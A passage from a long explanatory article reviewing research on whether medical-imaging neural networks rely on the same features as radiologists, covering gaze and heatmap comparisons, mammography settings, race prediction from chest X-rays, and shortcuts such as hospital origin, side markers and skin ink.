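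|---|---|---|
| Gaze of another radiologist | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Outline of the lung region | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| Heatmap, ordinary network | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Heatmap, network with attention gates | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Without the correction, a plain outline of the lung region matches a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze does, although the outline contains no information about disease. With the correction, the gated network's heatmap does as well as another radiologist's gaze, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as a colleague's is. But both corrected scores are close to zero. The radiologists hardly agree with one another once the shared routine is subtracted, so a heatmap needs little similarity to their gaze to match that level of agreement. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, another radiologist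 scored 0.56 and the heatmap 0.53.

*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports higher agreement among five radiologists on 41 chest X-rays, with correlations of 0.55 for horizontal gaze position and 0.58 for vertical. It attributes the agreement to routines learned in training, which the correction was meant to remove.

The resemblance between heatmaps and gaze also depends on the case. Kim, Zhou and Lipton, in *Do You See What I See?*, found that heatmaps of chest X-rays were closer to radiologists' gaze when the network's prediction was correct. Individual maps varied, but over a whole collection of X-rays, networks and radiologists often favoured similar regions for most findings. Shared features would explain this, but so would large, obvious abnormalities, which are easier to classify and also attract the eye.

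In 2026 the comparison still depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and a newer design called Vision Mamba on three kinds of image, including chest X-rays. They trained the networks only to classify, so gaze could not have influenced what the networks learned. Vision Mamba's heatmaps came close to human gaze on the medical images, but they could overlap with gaze almost perfectly by one measure and have almost no correlation with it by another. Each design also needed its own heatmap method, which may explain some of the differences between designs.

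Even a perfect heatmap would be hard to judge against gaze, because looking at something isn't the same as using it for a diagnosis. In *GazeXPErT* (2026), experts reading cancer scans spent less than 8 per cent of their time looking at tumours. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) notes that some fixations come from searching, tiredness or habit, and that knowing where experts look doesn't explain why a region matters. If a radiologist examines the top of a lung carefully and finds nothing, a network's heatmap may be blank there because the area didn't affect its score.

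Comparing named signs avoids some of these problems. Columbia University's *Interpretability* describes research on two late forms of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The researchers asked how strongly each of five signs in eye scans was associated with each form. Experts and the network agreed on all five signs for the dry form. For the wet form, they agreed only on the growth of new blood vessels, which was to be expected because that sign defines the wet form.

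### X-ray settings that affect only one of them

If radiologists and networks used identical features, changes in how a machine takes an X-ray should affect them in similar ways. Lotter and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance*, tested this on 28,278 screening mammograms from 22,626 women, including 324 exams followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. They compared radiologists' decisions with those of 11 leading models from a public competition and an ensemble of models from that competition. They examined seven acquisition parameters, adjusting for several clinical factors.

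Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom a reader correctly clears. For each standard deviation of extra X-ray exposure, the ensemble's specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points, which means about 45 more false alarms per thousand exams without cancer. The radiologists' specificity showed no clear change. Stronger compression of the breast lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points but had no clear effect on the ensemble's.

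AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, a report on the study, adds that a higher X-ray voltage was associated with slightly higher specificity for both the radiologists and the ensemble. It also gives similar overall sensitivities, 79.3 per cent for the radiologists and 76.9 per cent for the ensemble, so overall sensitivity alone would not have revealed the differences associated with other settings.

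These results fit the idea that the models used something in the image that varies with exposure and that radiologists ignore, such as graininess. But the study did not identify what the models used, and the exposure settings were not random. Machines generally give thick or dense breasts more exposure, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between those breasts and others. The models and radiologists may also have worked from different information, since radiologists in routine screening often have earlier mammograms to compare.

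A stricter test would X-ray the same tissue at several settings. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* describes a plan to study the effects of settings using surgically removed breasts. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, report that a commercial program's performance differed greatly across three machines in a Swiss screening programme. Their 22,673 exams included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per machine, so estimates of how many cancers the program finds on each machine are rough.

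### Agreement on where the cancer is

Some recent studies have found closer agreement. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), Taib, Partridge and colleagues used difficult mammograms from 600 women to compare a commercial program from Lunit with 1,258 trained readers in the British screening programme. To succeed, the program or reader had to mark where a biopsy had confirmed cancer and rate that spot suspicious enough for further tests.

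At the cut-off recommended by its maker, Lunit, the program correctly marked 87.5 per cent of 328 cancers and the average reader 83.2 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. When Taib and colleagues asked only whether the program had flagged the breast, the figure was 88.7 per cent. When the program flagged a breast with cancer, it had therefore nearly always marked the cancer itself. However, the scoring did not count any extra marks elsewhere in those breasts. Lunit paid for the research, though Taib and colleagues state that the company had no part in producing it.

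This result is compatible with Makino and colleagues' result, because a program can mark the right mass while fine detail elsewhere affects its score. A correct mark also doesn't show whether the program responded to the mass's brightness, outline or texture.

High overlap with radiologists' outlines has the same limitation. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 CT images. On average, the heatmap and the outline shared 72 per cent of their combined area. That is unusually high for such a coarse method, and the few lesions the heatmaps missed were mostly very small or faint. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM was less accurate than people at locating abnormalities, especially small or irregular ones.

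Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 15 cancers that Lunit's program missed but at least one radiologist caught, and 11 that the program caught but at least one radiologist missed. Fourteen radiologists then described the lesions. They identified masses in about 41 per cent of their readings for both groups, so lesion type alone did not explain the program's misses. The cancers the program missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 millimetres compared with 21 for those that radiologists missed. With only 26 cases, and poor to fair agreement among the radiologists describing them, the study cannot show which features led the program to find the larger cancers that some radiologists had missed.

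## How can a network tell a patient's race from an X-ray?

Neural networks trained on X-rays labelled with the patients' race can predict the race of new patients from their X-rays with high accuracy. Radiologists generally believe that a chest X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. There is no known sign of it for them to look for, and they aren't trained to look for one.

Networks can also predict a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, but sex has known effects on the body, whereas race is a social category. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people identify themselves with how others see them. They note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. They took their race labels from patients' own reports and studied patients recorded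 as Asian, Black or White.

A network that predicts this label must therefore rely on average differences between the groups in the hospitals studied. These could be differences in body build, illness or how technicians take the X-rays. Researchers have tested several possibilities.

### Accurate predictions at other hospitals

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' race from three large collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. On new X-rays from the same collection as the training data, the main network design had an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 for each racial group. On the other two collections its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, so the networks did not depend on a quirk of one hospital. Networks trained on other images also did well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 for chest CT scans from two outside collections, about 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and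 hand, and 0.81 for mammograms.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.66 on X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way the study's networks were trained lowered the score, but they could not check this without access to the images.

### Body build, disease and bone

The next step was to see how well simpler information predicts race without the image.

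| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

The networks also didn't seem to rely on signs of disease, because they did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality. Bone density was another possible clue, since some research has found that it is higher on average in Black patients. But when the researchers cut off the brightest part of the grey scale, where bone appears, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 in the Boston collection and 0.94 in the Stanford one. They could not confirm that this removed every trace of bone.

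One result that fits less well is the AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases. Balancing the diseases may have left fewer images to learn from, but the main text doesn't discuss the drop.

The paper's abstract concludes that race detection "is not due to proxies". That is too strong. Several weak cues can add up to a strong one, just as faint signals from many pixels do. Suppose that one cue has an AUC of A, and that its values follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. Then m independent cues of the same strength together have an AUC of

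$$\text{AUC}_m = \Phi\big(\sqrt{m}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. If A is 0.65, 18 such cues give an AUC of about 0.95 and 28 give 0.98. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them.

An X-ray contains much more about a patient's body than the hospital record does. For example, two people with the same BMI can carry their fat in different places. The tests show that the recorded values are not enough to predict race well, but a network could still be using finer details of body build and disease. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of these and other features could partly explain the predictions.

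### A signal in every part of the image

Gichoya and colleagues then trained networks on damaged X-rays. When they removed the coarse parts of the images and kept only fine detail, the networks still predicted race well, even after all recognisable anatomy had disappeared and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. When they blurred the images instead, the networks continued to predict race well until the blur was severe. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.

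Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms to find out what networks trained on sharp images relied on. In the X-ray study, the networks were trained on the damaged images. The results therefore show that both the coarse and the fine parts of an X-ray contain information about race, but they don't show which parts a network uses when it has the whole image.

The signal was also hard to trace to one part of the image. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 3 by 3 grid and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a network did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image, though some squares contained little information. Networks did better with the lungs removed than with the lungs alone, and best with the whole image.

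A signal that appears almost everywhere might come either from a different cue in each part of the body or from a property of the whole image, such as its contrast or the balance of dark and light greys. A whole-image property could survive even if the pixels were shuffled.

### Counting the greys

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested that possibility on 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from three American academic health centres and the Boston collection. They converted the images to 8 bits and calculated the percentage of pixels with each grey value, leaving out pure black, which often comes from image processing. Each X-ray became a list of 255 numbers with no information about shape, texture or position. Some information about body build remains, because a larger body changes these percentages.

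They then trained several kinds of model on these lists. The best decision-tree models, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74 within single data sets. On the combined data, the paper reports an AUC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from everyone else. Networks that received full images from one model of X-ray machine reached 0.99.

Counts of pixels by shade of grey predict race, but much less well than the images themselves do. On average, Black patients' X-rays had more pixels in a dark range that includes background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. Because tissues overlap in an X-ray, no shade of grey corresponds to a single tissue.

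### How much came from differences between hospitals?

When the X-rays are pooled, a model can also predict race by recognising where an X-ray was taken, since Black patients account for about 18 per cent of the Boston X-rays but 40 per cent of the others. The source is probably easy to recognise from the counts of each shade of grey, because Johnson and colleagues had adjusted the Boston images so that every shade occurred about equally often, whereas Burns and colleagues did not adjust the others in this way. A model that used only whether an X-ray came from Boston would have an AUC of 0.63.

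A rough calculation can estimate how well a model would do using both the source of an X-ray and its greys. The calculation covers every possible pair of one Black patient and one other patient, and assumes that the model always scores an X-ray from outside Boston higher than one from Boston. When both X-rays come from Boston, or both from elsewhere, it assumes that the model ranks them as well as the published tree models did, with AUCs of 0.60 for Boston and 0.66 for the other hospitals.

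| Black patient's X-ray | Other patient's X-ray | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | Boston | 39% | 100% |
| Boston | Elsewhere | 13% | 0% |
| Boston | Boston | 33% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 15% | 66% |

Overall, the model ranks about 69 per cent of the pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.69. Pooling the data raises the AUC above 0.60 and 0.66 even though the model has learned nothing new about patients.

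The reported AUC of 0.77 is higher than this, but it may be a mistake. The other three pooled results in the same table have AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70 and accuracies of 75 to 77 per cent. This one has an AUC of 0.772 and an accuracy of 68.5 per cent, which is lower than the accuracy of about 75 per cent from answering "not Black" every time. The two numbers may have been swapped. If so, the true AUC is 0.685, which matches the calculation almost exactly. But the paper's abstract also gives the higher figure, so the swap is only a suspicion.

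Differences between hospitals don't explain everything. Burns and colleagues also selected 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, taken at one institution on one model of machine, at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. The grey counts still predicted race, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69. Individual figures are unreliable, because the researchers trained each model only once and because another of their controlled tests gave an AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. But most results in single data sets were clearly better than chance.

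### How technicians take the X-ray

The greys in an X-ray depend partly on its acquisition parameters, which include the voltage, the exposure and the direction of the beam. A technician may X-ray a patient from the front, the back or the side, and often uses a portable machine for patients too ill to move. If technicians make some of these choices more often for one racial group than another, the choices can help a network predict race even if the patients' bodies don't differ.

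Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) as evidence that technical parameters such as the view contribute substantially to race prediction. According to the full title of Lotter's paper, reducing the influence of these factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias, a network's tendency to wrongly declare patients in some groups healthy more often than others.

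The finding weakens an assumption Gichoya and colleagues made. They pointed out that patients in the Boston and Stanford collections had been X-rayed in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Even within one hospital, patients may be X-rayed from different views or on different machines.

Gichoya and colleagues found that race prediction remained accurate when they trained networks on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. Burns and colleagues' full-image networks had an AUC of 0.99 on frontal X-rays from one machine model, and fixing the voltage and narrowing the range of exposures made no difference. They say they split the images at random, so some patients may have had X-rays in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the score. Even so, voltage and exposure can't be the main source of the signal in those images. The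 patient's position and the machine's processing could still contribute.

### Why race is harder to predict from heart scans

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 99,909 echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the beating heart) from Stanford and tested them on echocardiograms from Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. The AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.93 at Stanford to 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai, and the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.63–0.71. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60 for race, even on patients from that hospital.

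Duffy and colleagues suspected that the networks were predicting race through confounders, which are other traits that happen to be more common in one group. They tested this by choosing which patients to include. In one version, men made up half of both the White and the non-White patients. In others, men made up a growing share of the White patients and a shrinking share of the rest. As the imbalance grew, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, about the same as for sex. An imbalance in age had a similar effect, and across these experiments the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The test patients presumably had the same imbalance, because a network that had learned only to recognise sex would have an AUC of 0.5 for race in a balanced group.

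In the reverse experiment, networks predicted sex and age about equally well whatever the racial mix, which suggests that they had other, stronger features for those tasks.

These imbalances were artificial. In the real Cedars-Sinai data, men made up 58.5 per cent of the White patients and 54.1 per cent of the Black patients, a difference that alone would give an AUC of only 0.52. But the groups also differed in rates of high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and other conditions. A simple model given only a list of each patient's illnesses separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks did from the videos.

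Ordinary confounders could therefore account for most of the networks' performance on echocardiograms. But they leave much of the performance on chest X-rays unexplained, because predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build together gave a score of 0.65, while predicting it from the images gave more than 0.95. Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their conclusion to other kinds of image.

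The difference may lie in what each image shows. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024) describes networks that distinguished Black from White patients very accurately from a single MRI slice through the heart. They still did so when the researchers removed the heart from the image, but did poorly when the researchers cropped the image tightly around the heart. Heatmaps highlighted fat under the skin and imaging artefacts. An echocardiogram shows little besides the heart, so it may lack the parts of the body that help most. The echocardiogram videos were also only 112 by 112 pixels, which could have removed useful detail.

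### Encoding race without using it

All these networks were trained to predict race. A hospital would use a network trained to find disease, and such a network might contain information about race without using it.

A diagnostic network computes its final score from the weighted sum, w · h, of a list of numbers called an embedding, h. To find out whether the network encodes race, researchers freeze it and train a small model to predict race from h. Suppose h has two numbers, one that rises with the amount of fluid in the chest and one that differs between racial groups. The small model can predict race from the second number, but if the diagnostic weights are 2 and 0, that number has no effect on the diagnosis.

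More generally, if changing the cues related to race shifts the embedding by v, the weighted sum changes by

$$w \cdot (h + v) - w \cdot h = w \cdot v$$

This can be zero even when v is large enough to make race easy to predict, because whether the network uses race depends on w as well as v.

Finding that a network encodes race proves little, because networks trained only on everyday photographs encode it too. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained networks, some of which had never been trained on an X-ray. All six produced embeddings from which a simple model could tell Black from White patients, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90. A network trained on photographs of animals and furniture can't have learned race as a shortcut to diagnosing a lung disease. According to Sutariya and Petersen's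 summary, a related 2023 comparison by Ben Glocker and colleagues found that networks trained to diagnose a disease encoded race to about the same degree as one trained on everyday photographs, so the diagnostic training had added little or nothing.

Some networks may still use race. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, cues related to race help predict the label, so training can reinforce the network's use of them. Gichoya and colleagues go further and write that networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different groups. Their experiments don't support that claim, because they trained networks to predict race and, as they acknowledge, did not establish any new disparities in diagnosis.

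### Do diagnostic networks use race?

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that standard networks wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than White patients (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*). Using race as a shortcut could cause such a gap, but so could other things. Suppose a network measures only the amount of fluid in the chest and reports an effusion above a fixed amount. If effusions in one group tend to be smaller at the time of the X-ray, the network will miss more of them, even though it doesn't use race.

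Differences between the patients may explain much of the gap. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such disparities tended to disappear once Glocker and colleagues controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases. In a separate study, Glocker and colleagues tested a large pretrained model for chest X-rays. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, reports that the model's performance at detecting effusions was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

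*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) reports on 3,456 networks trained on the Boston X-rays with different diagnostic tasks, settings and training methods. For effusion, networks that encoded race more strongly also had larger gaps between Black and White patients in the share of effusions they missed, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers found similar correlations for age and sex, and conclude that diagnostic networks use demographic shortcuts.

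A correlation across networks doesn't prove that the encoding causes the gap, because a training setting could increase both. Yang and colleagues also tried methods that remove demographic information from the embeddings or give more weight to groups with poor results. These reduced the gaps on X-rays from the same hospital with little loss of accuracy. That is stronger evidence, though the methods also change other features.

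In 5 of 16 combinations of task and trait, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones at other hospitals. On average, the networks that encoded the least about patients' demographic traits had the smallest gaps elsewhere. But only one of the five outside collections included race, so this result is based mostly on age and sex.

Kim and colleagues tested use more directly. They took embeddings of 230,697 Boston X-rays from the six pretrained networks and trained a simple model to detect each of ten findings. They then subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear model could predict from the patient's race, trained the model again and compared the two AUCs:

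$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}(X - \hat{X}_{\text{race}})$$

X stands for the embeddings and X̂<sub>race</sub> for the part of them predicted from race. The researchers repeated this for 23 other characteristics, including sex and various illnesses.

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the embedding | Loss of diagnostic AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
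| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing information about heart failure from the embedding reduced performance twelve times as much as removing information about race, although heart failure was harder to predict from the embedding. The effect of removing a characteristic depended mainly on how closely it was associated with the finding in question, and less on how easily it could be predicted.

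The diagnostic models still performed unequally across racial groups. The AUC gap between the best and worst groups averaged 0.071, and removing race reduced it only to 0.070. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because it compares the extremes of four groups, some of them small. But the experiment shows that a gap can persist when a model makes almost no linear use of race. Yang and colleagues inferred from gaps that models use race, and this result makes that inference harder to support.

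After the subtraction, a model more complex than a linear one could still predict race from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also left the pretrained networks unchanged, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs to diagnose disease, which gives a network more opportunity to develop a shortcut. Both groups could therefore be right about the networks they tested.

### Cropping and masking the X-ray

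If much of the signal comes from outside the lungs, removing those areas should make race harder to predict. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease in frontal X-rays from Boston, then froze it and tested how well it encoded race. They compared ordinary images with three altered versions. In one, everything except the lungs and a margin around them was blacked out. Another was cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and the third had increased local contrast. The table gives the AUCs on X-rays from Boston and from Stanford, which supplied no training data.

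| Images | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lungs only | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| More local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping the X-rays. Cropping slightly reduced the encoding of race at Stanford, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but did not reduce it in Boston. They call cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they measured how much the networks encoded race, not whether the networks used it in diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford and rose slightly in Boston.

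An X-ray can contain much more information about race than a diagnostic network retains. With ordinary images (the first row), the diagnostic network encoded race with an AUC of only 0.64, whereas Gichoya and colleagues reached 0.94 when they trained the same network design to predict race from the same hospital's X-rays. The comparison is rough, because Sutariya and Petersen included Hispanic patients, had far fewer images, and took steps known to reduce bias, such as leaving out side views and randomly altering the training images.

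### What remains unexplained

The view, the balance of greys, body build and illness all help predict race, and differences between hospitals inflate some pooled results. None of these explains an AUC of 0.99 on full images taken with one model of machine at nearly fixed settings. The network may combine many weak cues, or it may use a strong one that nobody has found.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that compares two sets of X-rays and lists, in words, what is more common in each. The researchers applied it to X-rays that a vision transformer had confidently classified as those of White or Asian patients, and concluded that the transformer relied largely on non-biological confounders. But the transformer may not have used the differences that the system found.

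It is also unclear whether radiologists cannot see the relevant features or simply do not use them. Sutariya and Petersen call race imperceptible to radiologists, while Burns and colleagues say, more cautiously, that radiologists are not trained to recognise it and have not been proven able to. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Gichoya and colleagues report training radiologists on labelled X-rays and then testing them on new ones, which could help distinguish the two possibilities.

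## Is a signal that doctors cannot see a sign of disease or an artefact?

When a network predicts a diagnosis from a pattern that doctors don't recognise, the pattern may be an undiscovered sign of the disease. It may also be an artefact of how the image was made or handled. Or it may reflect something true about the patient, such as sex or build, that is merely more common among people with the disease. The network's AUC can't distinguish these cases.

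### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

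A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined AUC is higher because, as in the pooled race data, the hospital itself predicts the label. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

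The published figures are enough to estimate how much the hospital contributed. In about 73 per cent of the possible pairs of a patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Both come from Mount Sinai in 18 per cent and both from the NIH in 7 per cent. If the network always ranked Mount Sinai X-rays higher, and did as well within each hospital as Zech and colleagues measured, its AUC would be

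$$0.73 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 0.805 + 0.07 \times 0.733 \approx 0.93$$

This matches the reported result. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) shows the same effect in breast X-rays and calls it the AUC paradox.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95 per cent of those from the NIH and 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai. Some clues were easy to see, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in the network's final maps each indicated the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. The clues were therefore probably spread across the image, although each region also depends on pixels well beyond its borders.

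To test whether differences in disease rates encourage the shortcut, the researchers assembled five sets of patients, with 10,000 from each hospital in every set. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
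| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the diagnosis was linked to the hospital an X-ray came from, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana. It is less certain whether the shortcut made the network worse there, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and each AUC for Indiana has a margin of error of about 0.09.

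A network can also learn a shortcut and useful signs together. In the original data, the network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, while the networks trained on images from only one of them had AUCs of 0.756 and 0.725.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took all their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what these had learned.

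DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. For the second, they took both kinds of image from the region of Valencia in Spain, expecting fewer differences between the sources. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the training dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset.

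Such a fall could also occur without shortcuts, because X-rays chosen for publication probably show the disease clearly, whereas many people who test positive for the virus show little on an X-ray. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting Valencia X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

Heatmaps suggested that the letters marking left or right affected the scores, so the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's score rose from about one in a million to 50 per cent. The positive image's score fell only from 99.995 to 98.7 per cent, so other features must have kept it high. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative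 image's score more.

In another image without COVID-19, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images. The score rose several hundredfold but stayed below 1 per cent. These edits show that markers and shoulders can change a score. The comparison with random patches accounts for the effect of editing itself, but one pair of images can't show how often a marker determines the answer.

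DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Their experiments make this plausible but don't measure the share. They also trained a program to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the markers and made the lungs more opaque, so the training images did contain signs that a radiologist would use.

### Ink on the skin

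Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg isolated a suspected feature more cleanly. Doctors often draw in violet ink on the skin around a mole they plan to remove. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) with and without ink, and gave both versions to a convolutional network.

The network wrongly classified 17 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the inked photographs to leave only the mole, the number of errors fell to 3. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) quotes their conclusion that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and so its rate of false alarms.

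Because each mole served as its own comparison, differences between patients can't explain the result. Ink probably predicted melanoma in the training images because doctors more often mark moles that worry them. The experiment tested only the finished network, so it can't confirm this explanation. Scale bars can also mislead such a network. In a later study by Winkler's group, reported by Physician's Weekly, adding four types of scale bar to skin photographs left the network's specificity between 0 and 43.9 per cent.

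Doctors can see ink, scale bars and lettering perfectly well, which makes these artefacts easier to identify and remove than invisible ones.

### Cancers that nobody has found yet

Real disease can also produce signals that doctors struggle to locate. The psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues found that radiologists who could recognise an abnormal mammogram after a half-second glimpse could only guess where the abnormality was. They still did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one.

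A signal in the healthy breast suggests that the tissue as a whole is different. It doesn't prove this, because the same machine X-rays both breasts and would leave the same artefact in each. But radiologists have experience from other hospitals, so they are less likely than a network to have learned the peculiarities of one set of images.

Mirai, a neural network developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years. Sybil, from the same university, uses a single CT scan to estimate the risk of lung cancer over six years. Their developers trained them on scans of people whose later diagnoses they knew, and tested both at other hospitals, including one in Taiwan.

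Some artefacts can't explain how a network predicts a later cancer. If nobody suspects the disease at the time of the scan, the image can't contain ink or a medical device that a doctor used because of it. But people who later develop cancer may still be scanned on different machines from those who don't, for example if people with a family history of cancer tend to go to a specialist centre.

When a network predicts cancer from a scan that a radiologist read as normal, it may be detecting a small tumour that the radiologist overlooked rather than an invisible sign. Researchers can check for this by re-examining the scan once they know where the cancer appeared, or by excluding cancers diagnosed within a year or two of the scan. The network may also be measuring a visible risk factor, such as dense breast tissue or lung damage from smoking. That can help doctors decide whom to screen, but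 it isn't the same as detecting a tumour early.

A better test would compare the two breasts of the same woman. If a network could predict which breast will develop cancer, her age, her family history and the hospital's machine could not explain its success, because they are the same for both. The signal would have to come from something that differs between the breasts, most plausibly the tissue itself. A small difference in how the technician positioned each breast could matter only if it were linked to the side where cancer later develops.

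### When every hospital has the same confounder

External validation can reveal that a network depends on the peculiarities of one hospital, but not that it uses a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a tube. A network that detected tubes would do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but would miss patients in the emergency department who have no tube yet.

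Suppose that at every hospital 80 per cent of the X-rays with a pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A network that detected only the tube would have an AUC of 0.89 at each of them, but an AUC of 0.5 among untreated patients.

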